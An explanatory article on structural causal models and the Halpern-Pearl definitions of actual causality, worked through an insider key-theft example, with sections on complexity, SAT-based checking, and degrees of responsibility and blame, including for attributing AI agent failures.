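# Structural causal models for attributing responsibility and detecting harmful actions in AI and computer security

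## What a structural causal model is

A structural causal model describes mathematically how the events in a system depend on one another. It consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, an equation that determines its value from the values of others. Security investigators build these models after a breach to find out whether the damage would still have happened if one person or program had acted differently. More recently, developers have started building them for the same purpose for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools.

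*Causal Model Extraction from Attack Trees to Attribute Malicious Insiders Attacks* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example, simplified from a real case at an industrial partner. A company stores its master encryption key in encrypted form in a database, and the pass-phrase that unlocks it in a script. Two administrators, Suzy and Billy, have the privileges to read both. Someone steals the master key, and the logs show that both administrators read the script and the database. Suzy knows the system better, so the model includes an assumption that she preempts Billy, meaning that if she decrypts the key, he does not.

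Seven variables describe the case, each with the value 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. S.GetP and S.GetK stand for Suzy's reading of the pass-phrase and of the encrypted key, and S.DK for her decrypting the key. B.GetP, B.GetK and B.DK stand for the same acts by Billy. The last variable, *stolen*, stands for the theft. Three equations connect them:

- S.DK = S.GetP and S.GetK
- B.DK = B.GetP and B.GetK and not S.DK
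- stolen = S.DK or B.DK

These equations work in only one direction. The left side takes its value from the right, so the theft depends on the decryption but not vice versa.

All seven variables are endogenous, which means that their values are determined inside the model. Four more variables, the exogenous ones, stand for whatever outside the model led each administrator to read or not to read each item, and each of them sets the matching "Get" variable. A context is one assignment of values to all the exogenous variables. The logs show that all four reads took place, so the context here is (1, 1, 1, 1). The equations then determine every other value. Suzy has both items, so S.DK = 1. Billy has both too, but "not S.DK" is 0, so B.DK = 0. The theft variable is "S.DK or B.DK", so it equals 1. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, explains why the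 equations of an acyclic model, one without feedback, always have exactly one solution in a given context: the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones, and then solved in that order.

The modeller decides which variables are exogenous, and this choice matters because an exogenous variable can never be identified as a cause. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2001) discuss a forest fire for which the modeller takes the oxygen in the air for granted, and note that someone analysing fires on Mount Everest might not. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an investigator seeking legal evidence about a breach would make human acts endogenous, while one seeking a technical explanation of the intrusion would make the running services endogenous.

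The causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the second's equation. In the key case, arrows run from each person's two reads to that person's decryption, from both decryptions to the theft, and from S.DK to B.DK. The graph contains less information than the equations. An arrow shows that one variable influences another but not whether it prompts or prevents it, as Hitchcock (2021) points out about a similar model in *Pearl on Actual Causation*.

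The arrow from Suzy's decryption to Billy's is also the weakest part of this model. Ibrahim and colleagues call it arbitrary and draw it as a dashed line. A modeller might justify it by Suzy's higher privileges or her earlier arrival that morning, and might change it for other reasons. If the arrow is reversed, the same four log entries give B.DK = 1 and S.DK = 0, so in the model Billy decrypted the key instead of Suzy.

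### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its equation. It replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation alone. For example, under do(S.DK = 0), Suzy's two reads stay at 1, Billy's equation now yields 1, and the theft still happens. An intervention can change variables downstream of X but not those upstream. Hitchcock expresses this with a term from the philosopher David Lewis, saying that counterfactuals do not backtrack. Lewis pictured the change as a small miracle, in which Suzy has everything she needs but the decryption fails to occur.

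A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in the same case if some variable had been different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a procedure for evaluating one in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction (Pearl 2019, *Sufficient Causes*). Here is the procedure applied to the question "Would the theft have happened if Suzy had not read the encrypted key?"

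1. Infer the context from the evidence. The logs give (1, 1, 1, 1).
2. Intervene. Replace the equation for S.GetK with S.GetK = 0.
3. Recompute everything else in the same context. S.DK = 1 and 0 = 0. B.DK = 1 and 1 and not 0 = 1. The theft variable is 0 or 1, which is 1.

The theft would have happened anyway.

Inferring the context in the first step is trivial here only because the logs are complete. If the record of Billy's database access were missing, the investigator could not tell whether he had read the encrypted key, since Suzy forestalled him either way. If he had read it, the theft would have happened even without Suzy. Otherwise it would not have, because Billy would have had a pass-phrase but no key to use it on. The investigator therefore has to assign probabilities to the two contexts, which is how Halpern and Pearl make sense of probabilistic counterfactuals. *On Pearl's Hierarchy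 and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) includes these probabilities in its definition of a structural causal model, which has four parts: the exogenous variables U, the endogenous variables V, a set of functions F, and a probability distribution P(U). Each endogenous variable V<sub>i</sub> gets its value from a function f<sub>i</sub>(pa<sub>i</sub>, u<sub>i</sub>), where pa<sub>i</sub> are the values of its parents in the graph and u<sub>i</sub> are the values of the exogenous variables that affect it.

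### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels. Association (seeing) concerns how observing X changes one's belief about Y, intervention (doing) concerns the effect of an action, and counterfactuals (imagining) concern how a past case might have gone. The key example shows that the answers at these levels can differ widely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four reads happens on any given day with probability one half, independently of the others.

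| Activity | Question | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | On days when Billy does not decrypt the key, how often does a theft occur? | 4/13, about 31% |
| Doing | If the company makes it impossible for Billy to decrypt the key, how often will a theft occur? | 1/4 |
| Doing | If the company makes it impossible for Suzy to decrypt the key, how often will a theft occur? | 1/4 |
| Imagining | On the day of the actual theft, after all four reads, would it have occurred had Suzy not decrypted the key? | 1 |

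Billy doesn't decrypt in thirteen of the sixteen equally likely contexts, and the theft occurs in four of those thirteen, or 31%. This is higher than the 25% that results from blocking him, because Billy's failure to decrypt is partly a sign that Suzy got there first, and blocking him doesn't make her more active. A correlation in the company's records would mix the effect of stopping Billy with what his failure indicates about Suzy. The last two rows differ because 1/4 is an average over all days, and on this particular day Billy was holding both items.

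Experiments do not close that second gap. Pearl gives the case of a fire that needs both oxygen and a struck match. If two independent fair coins decide whether each is present, striking a match leads to fire half the time. Given only that no fire is burning, the probability that a match would have started one is one third. If a single fair coin decides both instead, striking a match still leads to fire half the time, so the experiment gives the same result. But if no fire is burning, oxygen must be absent too, so the probability that a match would have started one is zero.

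Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this. For almost all structural causal models, in a precise measure-theoretic sense, data from one level do not settle questions at the higher levels, and more data of the same kind will not help. Answering those questions requires some information about the mechanisms from another source. They consider a fully specified model essentially unattainable in many practical settings, though not in parts of physics or molecular biology. Such a model is probably easier to obtain for software than for most systems, since somebody wrote down the software's mechanisms.

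The same limit applies to system logs, even complete ones. Analysts often turn logs into a provenance graph, a record of which processes, files and network connections could have influenced which others. In *ProGQL* (2025), a query system for such graphs, a later event depends on an earlier one if the earlier event sent data to the place the later event's data came from, and started before the later event ended. This definition doesn't consider what would have happened without the earlier event. If Suzy's session had read forty files before it wrote out the decrypted key, a backward search from the key would return all forty. *HADES* (2024), on detecting attacks across a company's network, calls this problem dependency explosion, in which analysts conservatively treat each input to a long-running process as responsible for every later output. Logs also have no entry for the decryption that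 Billy would have carried out, because it never happened.

Transcripts of AI agents have the same weakness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who diagnoses a failure by reading the finished transcript cannot tell its cause from something that merely accompanied it. They cite a study that compiled a list of failure types from 150 recorded runs and found that verification failures were also frequent in successful runs.

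General causal knowledge is necessary for finding the cause of a particular event, but it is not sufficient. Philosophers distinguish type causality from actual causality. Halpern illustrates the first with "smoking causes lung cancer" and the second with the claim that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year. In security, "keeping pass-phrases in scripts leads to stolen keys" is a claim about type causality, while "Suzy's reading of the database caused this theft" is a claim about actual causality. Halpern and Pearl defend using a model that already contains causal relations to find causes, on the grounds that they are not trying to reduce causation to something else. The equations express general knowledge, such as that lightning can start forest fires, and Halpern and Pearl combine it with the facts of one fire to decide what caused that fire.

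### The but-for test

The standard legal test in such cases is the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. In *Bostock*, a 2020 employment discrimination case discussed in National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock*, the US Supreme Court described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A structural causal model makes the test exact. X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y, in a given model and context, if both actually hold and, for some other value x′, Y would not equal y under do(X = x′).

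The three-step calculation above already applied the but-for test to Suzy. Setting S.GetK to 0 does not prevent the theft, so her reading of the key is not a but-for cause of it, and setting S.DK to 0 gives the same result. Billy's reading of the key is not a but-for cause either, because Suzy still decrypts the key under do(B.GetK = 0). By this test, neither of them caused the company to lose its master key, even though both had everything they needed to take it.

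The verdict is even stranger when evidence is missing. As Pearl describes the standard in civil court, a defendant is liable if, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred without the defendant's action. Suppose Billy's database record is missing and the investigator puts the chance that he read the encrypted key at 30%. Then there is a 70% chance that no theft would have occurred without Suzy, so she is liable. If the record is later found and shows that Billy did read the key, that chance falls to zero and she is not liable, even though the record contains nothing about her.

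This is an example of preemption, in which one action brings about the outcome but a backup would have done so otherwise. Most people would still say that Suzy stole the key. Halpern and Pearl mention two fires advancing on a house, where many juries would consider the fire that arrived first the actual cause of the damage, even though the other would certainly have burned the house down.

According to Hitchcock, writers on causation have known since at least 1925 that the but-for test fails in such cases, and much of the field's history consists of attempts to repair it. Lewis published an influential counterfactual theory in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that over forty years of debate have cast doubt on every simple version of the idea. Structural equations seem to go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s.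 Pearl developed the present framework from 1995, and in 2001 he and Halpern published their first joint definition of an actual cause, which is an event that caused a particular outcome in a particular case. They revised the definition in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. That same year, Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Program Actions as Actual Causes* that nobody had yet studied causation in connection with violations of security protocols. They set out to separate the parties who merely broke a protocol's rules from those whose breach caused the violation. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, says that active research on attributing AI agents' failures dates from 2025–26, and treats an agent's run as a structural causal model in which one can intervene on a step and re-execute the rest. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, cite Halpern and Pearl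 as the inspiration for a similar procedure, in which they replace one step of a failed run, run the later steps again, and hold the step responsible if the failure turns into a success.

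## Testing whether an action was an actual cause

Under the but-for test, neither administrator caused the theft. Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause keeps this test but lets the investigator hold some variables, called the witness set, at their actual values. The investigator then changes the suspected cause and checks whether the outcome still occurs. In this case, the investigator holds B.DK fixed at its actual value, since Billy did not decrypt anything.

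### Halpern's three conditions

Take a model and a context. Let X be one variable or several, with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** For some witness set W, with actual values w, and some other setting x′ of X, φ does not occur under do(X = x′, W = w).
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

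AC3 removes irrelevant additions from causes. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing. AC2, the core of the definition, is the but-for test when the witness set is empty, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

Ibrahim and colleagues run the test on Suzy's reading of the encrypted key, with B.DK as the only member of the witness set:

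1. Set S.GetK = 0.
2. S.DK = 1 and 0 = 0.
3. B.DK stays at 0, its actual value, although its equation would now give 1.
4. The theft variable is 0 or 0, which is 0.

The theft no longer occurs, so AC2 holds. AC1 holds because both events were recorded, and AC3 holds automatically for a single variable. Suzy's reading of the key is therefore an actual cause of the theft. By the same calculation, so are her reading of the pass-phrase and her decryption.

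Billy's reading of the key is not an actual cause of the theft. It failed the but-for test, and freezing other variables can't change that result, because S.DK is 1 both in the actual case and under do(B.GetK = 0). The two reads are not a joint cause either. Changing both prevents the theft, but Suzy's read is a cause on its own, so the pair fails AC3.

Step 3 describes a situation that the model rules out, in which Billy has everything he needs, nobody has forestalled him, and he still does not decrypt. This may look like cheating, but Halpern defends it with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. People who blame Suzy point out that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't. They appeal to what actually happened, and the definition allows an investigator to freeze only facts that actually occurred.

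The verdict still depends on the assumption that Suzy preempts Billy. The same four log entries give three different answers under three assumptions:

| Assumption about the decryptions | Actual causes of the theft |
|---|---|
| Suzy preempts Billy | Each of Suzy's two reads, and her decryption |
| Billy preempts Suzy | Each of Billy's two reads, and his decryption |
| Neither preempts the other, so both decrypt | No single act, only an act of Suzy's together with one of Billy's |

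The logs record reads but not decryptions, so an investigator cannot use them to choose between the rows. Naming one thief requires separate evidence of who decrypted the key. In *Actual Causality Canvas*, a framework for applying the definition, Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues urge modellers to state preemption relations explicitly. These relations can be based on timing or on other grounds, such as a drone design that gives the remote control priority over the autopilot.

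### Overdetermination and omission

The last row of the table is a case of overdetermination, in which either of two actions was enough for the outcome. In Halpern's example, a forest fire starts after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes. If either alone would have burned down the forest, the match and the lightning together are the cause, and each is only "part of a cause". If the fire needed both, each is a cause by itself, since removing either one prevents the fire.

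Halpern sees some merit in a definition that distinguishes these two structures. He also says that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause under his definition. An investigator should therefore report the parts of causes too. Otherwise, the list of individual causes could omit a saboteur's action because someone else also did enough to cause the harm.

Omissions need no special treatment. Suppose an attacker exploits an unpatched server, and the model has the equation *exploited = attacked and not patched*. The actual values are attacked = 1 and patched = 0. Setting patched to 1 makes exploited 0, so the missing patch is a but-for cause. Ibrahim and colleagues see it as a strength of the definition that an exploit can be caused by an administrator forgetting a firmware update.

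But suppose the administrator, a colleague and the managing director could each have installed the patch. If each has a variable in the model, all three omissions pass the test, because any one of these people could have prevented the exploit. The equations don't specify whose job it was. To assign liability, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest asking about a "failure to do an expected job". What counts as expected has to come from outside the equations, for example from a theory of defaults.

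### How the original definition differs

Under Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 definition, the investigator may set the witness variables to values they never had. To show that Suzy's read is a cause, the investigator can suppose that Billy never read the key, so that the theft depends on Suzy alone.

This freedom would make Billy's read a cause as well, since one could equally suppose that Suzy never read the key. The original definition therefore adds a requirement, AC2(b). With the candidate at its actual value and the witness variables at their hypothetical ones, the outcome must still occur even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values. Billy's read is not a cause because it fails this requirement. If we suppose that Suzy did not read the key and Billy did, and then return B.DK to its actual value of 0, no theft occurs.

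In overdetermined cases, the original definition makes each action a full cause. If two arsonists each drop a match, for example, each is a cause of the fire because it would depend on his match if the other had not dropped one. But allowing hypothetical values also makes some strange things count as causes. Halpern and Pearl revised the definition in 2005 because of an example in which a prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires his own. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't fire it, and C kills the prisoner. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because it allows us to suppose that B fired and C did not, in which case the death would depend on whether A loaded the gun.

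The 2005 revision fixed that case but not all cases like it. In an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the two losing votes are not causes of the victory. But if there is also a third candidate who receives no votes, the two losing votes are causes under both older definitions. This is because we can suppose that eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, making the count 9–2–8. If one of the two losing voters then also switched to the third candidate, the winner and the third candidate would tie with 9 votes each.

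The 2015 definition excludes all of these suppositions. It does not need AC2(b), which holds automatically when the witness variables keep their actual values. It is also strictly stronger than the two earlier definitions. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both of them.

The 2015 definition's extra strictness is a drawback in some cases. Suppose that two companies dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river, and that 80 kg would have been enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the older definitions, whether the smaller polluter is also a cause depends on how much the larger one could have dumped. The smaller company is a cause if the larger one could have dumped 50 kg, because the smaller company's 60 kg would then have made the difference, but not if the larger one's only alternative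 was to dump nothing. Halpern says that the law would typically count the smaller company as a contributor, but asks whether that should depend on how much the other could have dumped. He would handle the case with degrees of responsibility and blame.

### Identical equations, different verdicts

There are also cases that none of the three versions gets right. In one that Halpern takes from Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. A security team might similarly launch a live exploit at a server only because a sandbox is protecting it. If we hold the attack fixed and remove the sandbox, the server fails, so the sandbox counts as an actual cause of the server's survival, even though nobody would have attacked without it.

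This case has the same structure as the stolen key. Once both administrators have read both items, Billy decrypts if and only if Suzy does not, and the theft happens if either decrypts. In the sandbox case, there is no attack if and only if there is no sandbox, and the server survives if there is a sandbox or no attack. A definition that uses only the equations and actual values must treat Suzy's decryption and the sandbox alike, although most people would call only the decryption a cause. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) had already concluded that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations", and added a theory of defaults.

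### Tests based on sufficiency

The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test is another way to handle overdetermination. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Two matches that were each sufficient alone therefore both count as causes. Halpern's 2008 paper gives a formal definition motivated by this test, under which a cause is always a single event. The paper also gives conditions under which this definition agrees with Halpern and Pearl's, and those conditions hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered. The comparison predates the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, under which the two matches are a cause only jointly.

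Preemption is harder for a sufficiency test. Billy's two reads together guarantee a theft in the model, because he decrypts the key if Suzy doesn't, though neither read guarantees it alone. If "sufficient" only means "guarantees the outcome", then Billy's reading of the key is a cause. A defender of NESS can reply that the process starting from the sufficient set must actually have been completed, and that Billy's never reached decryption. The test then needs an account of what counts as completing the process.

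*Causality & Control flow* (Künnemann, Garg and Backes, 2019) proposes a definition of actual cause for programs and distributed systems. It starts from sufficiency. A set of variables is a sufficient cause if the outcome still occurs when those variables follow their equations, whatever values the other variables take, and no smaller set has this property. Two people's actions are then one joint cause of a fire that needed both, but two separate causes of a fire that either could have started. Halpern's 2015 definition gives the opposite result in each case.

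To handle preemption, they add control-flow variables, which record the steps that the system actually reached, like a record of which lines of a program ran. One of their models of the rock-throwing case has a variable for each point in time that records whether the bottle has already shattered. Their proposed definition lets interventions change only the other variables, which hold data, and forbids departures from the actual control flow. Billy would therefore not count as a cause in the stolen-key example, because execution never reached his decryption.

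They also argue against taking the actual control flow as given, which earlier work by Datta and colleagues did. Suppose a system announces a result only if two voters agree, and both vote the same way. If their agreement is treated as a fixed fact, one person's vote guarantees the result, because the other vote has to match it. In reality, the result needed both votes. A definition therefore also has to account for how the actual path came about.

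Künnemann and colleagues tested their definition on 34 examples from the literature, including every scenario in Halpern's 2015 paper, and reported convincing results without using any theory of what is normal. The table compares the definitions on four kinds of case. The last is a security version of bogus prevention, an example in which a bodyguard gives an antidote although the assassin has decided not to use the poison.

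| Case | Halpern and Pearl, 2001 | Halpern, 2015 | Künnemann and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome needed both actions | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | The two are a joint cause |
| Either action was enough | Each is a cause | The two are a joint cause | Each is a cause |
| One action preempted the other | Only the action that took effect | Only the action that took effect | Only the action that took effect |
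| A patch protects a server that nobody attacks. Did the patch cause the server's safety? | Yes | Only as part of a cause, together with the absence of an attack | No |

The two camps argue most directly about the last row. Halpern finds it not so unreasonable to call the antidote part of a cause, since the victim would have died if the assassin had used the poison and the bodyguard had done nothing. Anyone who disagrees can exclude the antidote by treating the poisoning as abnormal. Künnemann and colleagues answer that it is often unclear what is normal. They add that the variable Halpern and Hitchcock introduced for the neutralising reaction, to fix the example, is in effect a control-flow variable.

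Künnemann and colleagues also object that the standard model of the rock-throwing case fixes in advance who hits first. Halpern notes that the context can determine this instead. They reply that the context is not always enough, because a program's path often depends on data it computes while running.

The 34 examples are weaker evidence than they might seem, because Künnemann and colleagues had to build a control-flow model for each, and the modelling choices can be delicate. In one example, an assassin shoots a woman before the poison she drank can take effect. The model needs separate variables for "she was shot" and "she was not shot while the poison was taking effect", because the absence of a shot might only mean that she has not been shot yet. Künnemann and colleagues do not claim that their modelling principles are universal. Halpern also answers several counterexamples by adding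 variables to the model, so much of the dispute is about how to model the examples. The proposal is most convincing for software, where control flow is well defined. It is less clear what control flow would mean for two administrators at their desks.

### The cost of finding a cause

All versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition take a lot of computation to check, mainly because *n* other variables give 2<sup>n</sup> possible witness sets. Computer scientists classify such problems by what it takes to confirm an answer. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly verify a "yes" answer given the right evidence, and in co-NP if the same is true of a "no" answer. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

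| Definition | Complexity of checking a candidate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete | Some hypothetical setting must pass AC2(b) for every subset of the remaining variables |
| Updated (2005) | D<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete | The same difficulty, plus a check for minimality |
| Modified (2015) | D<sub>1</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete | An NP problem (AC2) combined with a co-NP problem (AC3) |
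| Modified, single-variable candidate | NP-complete | AC3 holds automatically |

When the candidate cause is a single variable, a witness set is enough to verify it, because anyone who has the set can solve the equations and see that the outcome disappears. Halpern proves that finding a witness set can be hard by turning any Boolean formula into a causal model. The formula's variables all copy one other variable, which is actually 0, and the outcome depends on that variable and the formula. Setting the copied variable to 1 changes every copy to 1 except those in the witness set, which stay at 0. Choosing a witness set therefore determines which of the formula's variables are true, and a suitable set exists if and only if the formula can be satisfied.

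The same connection makes the problem manageable in practice, because programs called SAT solvers have become very good at satisfying Boolean formulas. Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, translate AC2 into a single formula for models whose variables are all 0 or 1. It contains the following requirements:

- The outcome does not occur.
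- The exogenous variables have their actual values.
- Each candidate variable has the opposite of its actual value.
- Every other variable either obeys its equation or has its actual value.

The "or" in the last requirement lets the solver choose the witness set. The formula for Suzy's reading of the key has exactly one solution, in which S.GetK, S.DK, B.DK and the theft are all 0 and the other three reads are 1. The formula for Billy's reading has no solution, because S.DK is 1 whether it obeys its equation or keeps its actual value. To check minimality, the method solves a similar formula in which the candidate variables can take either value.

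Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on 12 models. One was a fuller version of the stolen-key case, with three suspects and 36 variables. Checking a three-event candidate took about a millisecond, while a brute-force search either failed to finish in five minutes or used too much memory. Models with more than 4,000 variables took under five seconds. Earlier search strategies, for the original definition, had handled fewer than 30 variables. But the largest models were artificial and consisted mostly of binary trees. The largest version of the stolen-key case had eight suspects and 91 variables.

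*From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) recasts the problem as optimisation, using integer linear programming and MaxSAT, a variant of SAT that satisfies as many requirements as possible. Checking a candidate cause took seconds on models with more than 8,000 variables, and MaxSAT was often faster than integer linear programming. When the investigator has no candidate, the paper offers a method for finding a cause, which took minutes to run.

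### Finding every cause, or estimating how much each matters

An investigator who wants to divide responsibility among everyone involved may need more than a single cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first algorithm that provably finds all actual causes under the 2015 definition and reports nothing else. The algorithm starts from the opposite of the outcome and works backwards.

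In the key case, the algorithm would start from "no theft" and work out which combinations of values are compatible with it; both decryption variables must be 0. The algorithm then builds a map of sets of variables to test, starting from the outcome. At each step it can keep a variable, replace it with its direct causes, or drop it. One of the sets it reaches from the two decryptions contains S.GetK and B.DK. The algorithm tries each way of dividing a set into a candidate and a witness set, and looks up whether the witness set's actual values are compatible with "no theft". S.GetK passes as a candidate with B.DK as its witness. Apart from the theft itself, the full list of causes is Suzy's two reads and her decryption.

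Guaranteeing a complete list of causes takes a lot of time and memory. On random models with 15 variables, the average time ranged from 0.3 seconds when few variables influenced each other to 773 seconds when most did, and the slowest run took about 1,600 seconds. With 16 variables, the algorithm ran out of memory on a 32 GB machine. Adding memory would help little, because each further yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations to store. SAT-based tools were faster on the same models, but they look for only one cause. An investigator can therefore easily check a named suspect in the 36-variable version of the stolen-key case, but that version is too large for this algorithm to list every cause.

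Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the exhaustive search for a witness set that reveals the outcome's dependence on a candidate with a measure of how often a randomly chosen set reveals it. Their score, called probabilistic causal impact, combines whether the outcome would have changed if the candidate had been different and whether it would have persisted if the candidate had stayed the same. They estimate both by sampling witness sets and alternative values.

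A simplified calculation for the key case, using only the first question, shows the effect. Suppose a separate coin flip decides whether each variable other than the candidate and the theft joins the witness set. Suzy's reading of the key makes a difference whenever B.DK is in the set and S.DK is not, which happens a quarter of the time, so it scores 1/4. Billy's reading scores 0 because it never makes a difference.

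Urbaniak and colleagues give the example of a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. The bank would still have rejected her if she had been a man with the same credit, or a woman with better credit, so neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause. But if we hold fixed that she never failed a credit check, she would have received the loan as a man, so her gender is an actual cause and her credit is not. SHAP, a widely used method for explaining predictions, divides responsibility between the two roughly evenly. The new score correctly ranks gender above credit when it uses witness sets, but reverses the order without them.

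The score agreed with actual causality in all ten checks on a synthetic model that included overdetermination and preemption. It also remained usable on problems too large to enumerate exactly within an hour. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a candidate's score is positive if and only if the candidate is an actual cause. But sampling can miss a rare witness set, and in the worst case finding it takes as much work as an exhaustive search. A score near zero may therefore mean either that the action made no difference or that the sampling missed the circumstances in which it did.

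## Dividing responsibility among several agents

Two people can both cause a breach without being equally responsible for it. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) measures an action's degree of responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must be changed from their actual values to make the outcome depend on that action. An action that is not a cause has degree 0.

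The main example is an election with eleven voters. A voter's degree of responsibility for the result is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that must change to make that voter's vote decisive. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote decides the result. Five other voters would have to switch, making the count 6–5, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. The five losing voters have degree 0.

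The degree of responsibility also measures how well a system tolerates faults. A component with degree 1 is a single point of failure. If three components each have degree 1/3, the system survives the failure of any two.

An investigator must know all the relevant facts to assign degrees of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what the agent believed before acting. It is the average of the agent's degrees of responsibility in the situations the agent considered possible, weighted by the probability the agent gave each one. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that one rifle holds a live bullet and the rest hold blanks, but not which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

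An agent's degree of blame depends on which beliefs are used to calculate it. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Her degree of blame for the death is 0 given her actual beliefs, but high given the beliefs she would have had if she had known the side effects and checked the patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern report that legal theories differ on whether to use the agent's actual beliefs, the beliefs the agent should have had, or beliefs formed after the event. Their measures of responsibility and blame do not consider intention.

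### Degrees in the stolen-key case

Chockler and Halpern built their measure on the 2001 definition of an actual cause. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, witness variables keep their actual values, so k, the number of witness variables whose values change, is always zero. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed system for auditing groups of AI agents and robots, instead uses 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of variables in the cause and |W| is the number in the witness set. An action that belongs to several causes gets the highest of their values.

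Suzy's reading of the encrypted key is a cause by itself, and the witness set contains only Billy's decryption variable, B.DK. Its degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. If neither administrator preempts the other, a cause consists of one act by each of them and the witness set is empty, so the degree is also 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2.

| Assumption | Each of Suzy's acts | Each of Billy's acts |
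|---|---|---|
| Suzy preempts Billy | 1/2 | 0 |
| Billy preempts Suzy | 0 | 1/2 |
| Neither preempts the other | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Suzy preempts Billy, who never read the encrypted key | 1 | 0 |

Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 whether she alone decrypted the key or she and Billy both did. It drops from 1 to 1/2 if the investigator discovers that Billy read the encrypted key, even though his reading it had no effect on the theft.

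Billy's score of zero is also debatable. Urbaniak and colleagues discuss the standard example of a desert traveller with two enemies, one of whom poisons his water while the other empties his canteen. If the traveller dies of thirst, the poisoner is not an actual cause of his death, but they think the poisoner still bears some responsibility. Their probabilistic score gives 1/3 to the enemy who emptied the canteen and 5/24 to the poisoner, because it also averages over cases in which only one of them acts.

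Researchers disagree about whether the 2004 measure carries over to the 2015 definition. Du and Chen say that their formula recovers it. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for keeping forensic records of multi-agent AI systems, adopts the 2015 definition but calls the 2004 measure inapplicable because no variable takes a value other than its actual one. It reports the size of the witness set as a separate measure. In *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (2026), Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, including Chockler, use 1/|X|, which ignores the witness set, and credit the idea to the 2004 paper.

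In the 11–0 election, all three formulas give 1/6. Under the 2015 definition, any six of the votes together are a cause, so the five votes that the older definition changed hypothetically are now part of the cause, and nothing needs to be held fixed.

The stolen key case is different because Suzy's act is a cause only if B.DK is held at 0, its actual value. The 2004 measure therefore counts no changes and gives her a degree of responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern reach the same result for the parallel case of two people throwing rocks at a bottle. Du and Chen's formula counts the held variable and gives 1/2. The two measures agree only if the modeller rules out scenarios in which an accurate thrower misses, as Chockler and Halpern suggest one might. The modeller then has to suppose that Billy never threw, which is one change, so the 2004 measure also gives 1/2. Du and Chen's claim therefore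 holds for simple overdetermination, but for preemption it depends on which scenarios the modeller allows.

The dispute makes no difference for some models, such as fault trees, which are diagrams that show how component failures combine, through "and" and "or", to bring down a system. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows that the causes identified by the 2015 definition depend only on which combinations of basic failures are enough to bring down the system, not on how the tree arranges them. Because the tree has no "not", undoing one failure can never cause another, so freezing a variable never helps to prevent the outcome. The stolen-key model represents preemption with a "not" in Billy's equation.

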